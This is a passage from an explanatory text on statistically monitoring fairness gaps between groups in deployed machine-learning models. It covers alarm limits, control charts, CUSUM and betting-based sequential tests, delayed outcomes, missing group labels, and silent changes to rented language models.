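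In two versions of the experiment, each round continued training the previous round's model. In the other two, each round restarted from an earlier model and only the training text was new. The model wrote the biographies either by completing the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of real ones or by imitating three examples:

| Round | Continued, completions | Continued, imitations | Restarted, completions | Restarted, imitations |
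|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |
| Accuracy after round 5 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 78.0% | 81.8% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic text consistently amplifies gender bias before other signs of decline become obvious. The score rises in the first round of all four versions, and in the direction of existing stereotypes: the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. But the scores are reported without uncertainty intervals, and in the third column the score drops by more than three points in one round and rises by more than four in the next. Noise of that size could account for much of the difference between the versions.

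The second column contradicts the claim of steady amplification. The score rose to 18.82 in the second round and then fell almost to where it had started, while accuracy dropped from 80.1% to 71.7% on a task where guessing would score 50%. On a general knowledge test with four answer choices, the same model ended at 24.6%, about the 25% expected from guessing. Comparing only the first and last rounds, as in the two-date comparisons in Healthy People 2020, would show almost no change in disparity.

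## Building a monitoring rule

A monitoring rule defines in advance which results will count as an alarm. The team chooses the groups, base metric, time window and reference period, then estimates each group's value, compares the results with a limit and decides how to respond. If it made these choices after seeing the data, it could almost always find a grouping or a starting month that made the gap look better or worse.

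### Groups and base metric

The base metric should reflect the harm that the model could do. Roy and colleagues work through three hospital models. For predicting readmission and sepsis, they prioritize the share of true cases that the model misses in each group, because a missed patient goes without help. For sepsis, they also require the overall alarm rate to stay fixed, since staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore real ones. For predicting death in hospital, calibration within each group matters most, because doctors use the probability itself when they discuss care with families.

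Every extra metric or grouping adds more chances of a false alarm. Four base metrics and three groupings, checked monthly, make 144 tests a year, and at the 5% level about seven would raise an alarm even if nothing were wrong. A team can limit false alarms by using one metric and one grouping for alarms and keeping the others for investigation.

The minimum group size also needs to be set in advance. The monitoring system in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* has a default minimum of 200 cases, but its test used a minimum of 500, which excluded two small racial groups that the default would have kept.

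### Time window and reference period

A longer window gives more precise estimates but delays the alarm. A month has a third as many cases as a quarter, so moving from quarterly to monthly checks multiplies standard errors by √3, or about 1.7.

A rolling three-month window, updated every month, keeps the larger sample without waiting for the quarter to end. But successive windows share two-thirds of their cases, so one unlucky month can keep an alarm going for three updates. A real fall also takes three months to show its full size.

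The reference period should be long enough to keep the error in its estimated gap small, and it should cover a full year if the cases vary by season. A team should avoid picking a period for its unusually narrow gap, because part of that narrowness was probably luck and the gap will tend to widen afterwards. Comparing each month only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. A group that loses half a percentage point every month loses six points in a year without ever showing a large monthly change.

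### An alarm limit for five groups

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.85 in each of five groups, and each group has 400 cases a month. The standard error of a group's monthly accuracy is √(0.85 × 0.15/400), or 0.018. The expected max-min gap is 2.33 times this, or about 0.04. The studentized range puts the 5% limit at 3.86 standard errors, or about 0.07, and the 1% limit at 4.60, or about 0.08.

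A single check at the 5% level has a 95% chance of raising no false alarm. Twelve independent checks have a chance of only 0.95¹², or 54%, so there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The table compares four rules. The last column shows how likely a single check is to raise an alarm after one group's true accuracy has fallen to 0.80:

| Rule | Limit on the gap | False alarm within a year | Alarm after the fall |
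|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 5% level | 0.069 | 46% | 49% |
| Monthly, 1% level | 0.082 | 11% | 28% |
| Monthly, 0.43% level | 0.088 | 5% | 20% |
| Quarterly, 5% level | 0.040 | 19% | 94% |

The quarterly rule detects the fall far more reliably if the fall lasts the whole quarter. To compare it fairly with monthly checks, the team can set the monthly limit at 0.078, so that three checks together have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Those three checks would detect the fall about 70% of the time, but in about a third of cases the alarm would come after the first month. Monthly checks are therefore better for large, sudden failures, and quarterly checks for smaller, lasting changes.

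### Detecting a change from a known gap

These limits test whether there is any gap, which isn't useful if the team already knows there is one. Take a model with the reference accuracies below, measured over a year with 4,800 cases per group. Its true gap is 0.10, so the monthly gap would exceed 0.07 in more than nine months out of ten, even if nothing changed.

| Group | Correct out of 400 this month | Accuracy this month | Reference accuracy | Change | Change in standard errors |
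|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| B | 351 | 0.878 | 0.88 | −0.002 | −0.1 |
| C | 326 | 0.815 | 0.87 | −0.055 | −3.1 |
| D | 342 | 0.855 | 0.85 | +0.005 | +0.3 |
| E | 320 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Comparing this month's gap with the reference gap wouldn't help either, since both are 0.10. The drop in group C is visible only in a test on each group's change. With p as the group's accuracy over both periods, the standard error of that change is

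√(p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/4,800))

*Statistical process control via p-values*, a 2026 paper on control charts, describes how to turn several such tests into one alarm. The analyst calculates a two-sided p-value for each group, multiplies the smallest by the number of groups, and raises an alarm if the result is at or below the chosen level. Group C's p-value is 0.002, and five times this is about 0.01, so the month triggers an alarm at the 5% level. Holm's procedure then identifies the groups responsible by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Here it identifies only group C.

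The paper allows the analyst to use twice the average p-value instead. That version would miss this drop because the four unchanged groups keep the average high. A test on the gap in shifts would miss it too, since that gap is 0.06 and its 5% limit is about 0.07.

Every later month is compared with the same reference values. If group C's accuracy in the reference year was too high by chance, C will seem to have declined in every later month. Repeated alarms about one group are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent alarms.

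### One chart for the gap or one for each group

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation. *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts* (2018) describes the standard design, which has a centre line for the expected value and limits on either side that contain 99.73% of points while the process is stable. Engineers estimate the limits in a reference phase. A single chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 points. If five groups each had a chart with one point a month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 15%.

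Whether separate group charts or a gap chart is more sensitive depends on how the groups change. Suppose all five groups start at 0.85 and both designs have a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. If one group falls to 0.80, separate charts detect this in the first month about 58% of the time and a gap chart about 49%. If another group also rises to 0.90, the gap chart does slightly better, at 90% against 83%, because it combines the two changes. If all groups fall together, the gap chart detects almost nothing.

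Engineers face a similar problem when one machine fills many bottles at once through parallel nozzles. In *Statistical process control of multiple stream processes* (1995), Mortell and Runger developed charts for such processes. According to Quality America, which sells quality-control software, Mortell and Runger recommended plotting the average of all streams on one chart and their range or standard deviation on another. For a model, this means one chart for average accuracy and one for the max-min gap. The first detects a decline common to all groups, and the second detects most changes that widen the gap between the highest and lowest groups.

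The older design, called a group chart, raises an alarm when the same stream has the highest or lowest reading several times in a row. This is a good reason to record which groups are highest and lowest each month. If five groups have the same true accuracy, there is only a 0.8% chance that the same one will have the lowest measured accuracy in all four months of a given period. But as Quality America points out, the method works badly if two streams shift by a similar amount, because they take turns at the extreme.

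Epprecht, Barbosa and Simões (2011), in *SPC of multiple stream processes*, criticize the group chart for ignoring variation common to all streams, and chart the difference between each stream and the average of all streams instead. Applied to a model's groups, this chart would keep a difficult winter from setting off every group's alarm but would still show a drop in one middle group. Liu, MacKay and Steiner (2008), in *Monitoring Multiple Stream Processes*, propose statistics, including one based on an F test, that detect changes in the overall mean as well as in individual streams.

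### Adding up evidence over several months

A chart based on each month's results alone is slow to detect small changes. An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, combines current and past results, for instance by adding 20% of this month's accuracy to 80% of last month's average. In the example with 400 cases per group, a permanent fall of 0.02 in accuracy would cross a single-month limit about once in 27 months, but an EWMA chart would usually detect it within a year.

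A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far the metric has exceeded its reference value. Roy and colleagues used one to monitor the gap in equalized odds between two insurance groups in simulated patients. If Sₜ is the gap in window t and μ₀ its average over eight reference windows, the sum is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − μ₀ − 0.005)

The subtraction of 0.005 stops trivial excesses from adding up, and the alarm sounds when C reaches a limit. Each window had 1,200 patients. The limit was a multiple of the standard deviation of the gap in the reference windows, with a minimum of 0.15. The table shows the results for 48 simulated streams, each with one real shift:

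| Limit, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Average delay, in windows | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

The delays cover only the shifts that the chart detected, so they understate the drawbacks of a strict limit. The simulation used three sets of randomly generated patients. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population may not suit another.

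The short reference period is probably part of the reason. The gap had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across windows, so its average over eight windows has a standard error of about 0.018. If μ₀ is too low by that amount, the sum grows by 0.013 per window even if the model hasn't changed, and reaches the typical limit of 0.31 after about 24 windows.

The reference value also determines which problems cause an alarm. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports CUSUM results for 21 combinations of model and data set, with a conventional limit of 0.1 on the disparity. Nine set off an alarm within two steps of deployment because their disparity was already above 0.1. Five did so seven or eight steps into a simulated shift, and seven never did. In one of those seven, the disparity rose from 0.010 to about 0.13 but did not stay high long enough to build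 up a large cumulative sum.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Many dashboards repeat an ordinary significance test every time new data arrive. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade other AI systems, ran such a rolling test on data streams with no drift. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one data set and 67% from another.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every case. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that a model treats two groups differently. The auditor takes one case from each group and records a value between 0 and 1 for each, such as whether the model selected the person or whether its prediction was correct. To test for equal true positive rates, the auditor uses only people whose true outcome is positive. If the values are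 Y_a and Y_b, the sceptic's wealth becomes

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(Y_a − Y_b)]

The bet, λ, lies between −½ and ½, and an algorithm sets it using only earlier cases. If the groups have equal averages, the expected multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the wealth as often as they like and reject equality as soon as it reaches $20.

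Suppose the model selects 60% of group a and 40% of group b, and λ is 0.2. Wealth rises by 20% in the 36% of pairs where the model selects only the person from a, and falls by 20% in the 16% where it selects only the person from b. Wealth typically reaches $20 after about 100 pairs. Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. If accuracy is 0.85 in one group and 0.80 in the other, reaching $20 takes about 700 pairs even with the best constant bet.

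Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected permutation tests were sometimes faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. A corrected version halved the significance level at each check, which makes it extremely strict by the twelfth. It was usually slower than the betting test.

For more than two groups, "Auditing Fairness by Betting" suggests putting the groups in a row and betting on each pair of neighbours. Five groups need four games, and the auditor rejects equality if the wealth in any game reaches $80. This works poorly when neighbours differ only slightly. Groups with accuracies of 0.89, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81 have a max-min gap of 0.08, but neighbours differ by only 0.02. Detection time grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference of 0.02 takes about 16 times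 as long to detect as one of 0.08. Betting on all ten pairs raises the threshold to $200, but because wealth grows exponentially, reaching $200 takes only about a fifth longer than reaching $80. Betting on all pairs is therefore usually better for monitoring a max-min gap.

The test keeps its guarantee if both groups' averages drift over time, as long as they remain equal to each other. It will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but may miss one that closes again. Detection can be slow, because the proof allows a delay as long as the fair period before the change. To limit the delay, a team could restart the test every year, accepting a separate 5% risk of a false alarm each time.

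To tolerate a gap of up to ε, the auditor subtracts ε from each difference and plays one game in each direction, with a threshold of $40. The bets in these games must not be negative, because a negative bet would make money whenever the gap was within the tolerance. The range of bets given in the paper includes negative values, which would invalidate the guarantee.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor estimates the current disparity after every event instead of testing whether one exists. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors for systems whose decisions change the people being judged. In its lending example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by one point and defaulting lowers it by one. The monitor receives each borrower's group and score, the bank's decision and the repayment result. It removes the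 known changes from every past score, averages the adjusted scores to estimate where the group started, and adds the changes back to estimate where the group is now. It outputs an interval for the difference between two groups' average scores.

This method can track drift when the bank's lending policy is unknown, but the user must know how each event changes a group's average. A change from an unexpected cause, such as a software fault, would make the interval wrong. The formula is also conservative. With 400 observations per group, the 95% interval extends about 30% of the score scale in each direction. The monitor covers two groups and assumes outcomes arrive immediately.

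Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness* that an interval whose guarantee applies to each moment separately will almost certainly be wrong at some point in an endless run, even if its chance of error at each moment is small. A uniform guarantee limits the chance of ever being wrong. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) provides monitors with each type of guarantee for systems whose behaviour follows fixed but unknown probabilities. Cano and colleagues also show that no monitor can work for every kind of drift, because a system that has always behaved one way could reverse tomorrow without any sign in its past data.

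Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test whether the gap between two groups exceeds a tolerance. After each query to the model, they compare how well the data fit a gap within the tolerance and a gap beyond it. The audit can end with evidence of a violation or, unlike the betting test, with evidence of compliance. If the true gap is close to the tolerance, the audit often runs out of queries without an answer. The method assumes the model doesn't change, and its stopping limits don't exactly guarantee error rates.

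### Late outcomes and missing group labels

All tests of accuracy need true outcomes, which may arrive late. Outcomes that arrive early are often unrepresentative. A borrower can default on a two-year loan within months, but repaying it on schedule takes the full two years, so the first outcomes will be mostly defaults. A team can avoid this by defining an outcome with a fixed deadline, such as default within 12 months, and calculating the gap only for loans that are at least 12 months old.

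Until then, it can compare the groups' predictions, as Ghosh and colleagues do. Before monitoring begins, their system requires the developer to define the groups, identify the data field that records membership, calculate starting values from the training data and set alarm thresholds.

Outcomes can also mislead because people act on the predictions. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) lists this among the unsolved problems of hospital monitoring. If a warning leads to care that prevents a readmission, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the data. If this care works better for one group, the groups' false positive rates can diverge even though the model hasn't changed.

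Missing group labels create uncertainty that a larger sample doesn't remove. Suppose a fifth of a group's members leave the question blank and the model's accuracy for the others is 0.85. The accuracy for the whole group could then be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.88. Guessing the labels from names or addresses fills the blanks but tends to hide disparities. If two equally large groups have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80, and random errors assign a fifth of each group to the other, the measured accuracies are 0.88 and 0.82. The measured gap is then 0.06 instead of 0.10, and if the guessing method later improved, the disparity would appear to grow even if the true gap stayed the same.

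### When a provider changes the model

An organisation that rents a language model may not know when the model changes. Facchini's audit of start-up investment decisions, described earlier, started with four models in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only GPT-4.1 remained under its old name, and its overall pattern of bias had changed.

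Facchini distinguishes "version drift", when a provider changes how it runs a model, from "product drift", when it replaces or removes the model. In October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months, while under New York City's hiring law an audit is valid for up to a year. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than its own notice period required.

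In all 16 runs of the audit, which covered models from five providers, founders from elite universities received more money than others, but the size and form of this bias changed. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received funding, however, the elite advantage in investment size fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An organisation that relied on the old audit and tracked only the size of investments would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. The comparison also spans a year, so Facchini can't attribute the whole difference to the new model.

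Facchini recommends auditing several models of the same kind, recording which model version produced each response, and repeating the audit whenever the model changes rather than only on a fixed schedule. Facchini couldn't tell from the outputs alone whether OpenAI had altered how it ran GPT-4.1 or silently replaced the model behind the name. An organisation can also send the same test cases every week to help detect changes that providers may not announce. A new model needs a new reference period, but the old one is worth keeping to show how the replacement affected each group.

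### What to record beside the gap

Each monthly record should allow someone else to recalculate the gap and work out why it moved. Beside the gap itself, it needs:

- every group's value and sample size, including the number of cases that the base metric counts
- the names of the highest and lowest groups
- overall performance
- the alarm limit, the reference period and the smallest gap that the sample could reliably detect
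- the model version, the decision threshold and the population to which the organisation applied the model
- the share of cases with missing outcomes or group labels

Reporting the smallest detectable gap keeps readers from mistaking a lack of data for fairness. In the simulated audits by Roy and colleagues, the gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and wasn't statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest group had so few positive cases that the audits could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more.

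Recording changes in the population a model is used on can prevent a long investigation. Davis, Walsh and Matheny followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In a typical month of its first year, one in 19 flagged patients had either outcome. In February 2021 the figure abruptly worsened, and in a typical month afterwards it was one in 136. The hospital had started to use the model on a much broader population, and among the original kinds of patients the figure was still one in 22.
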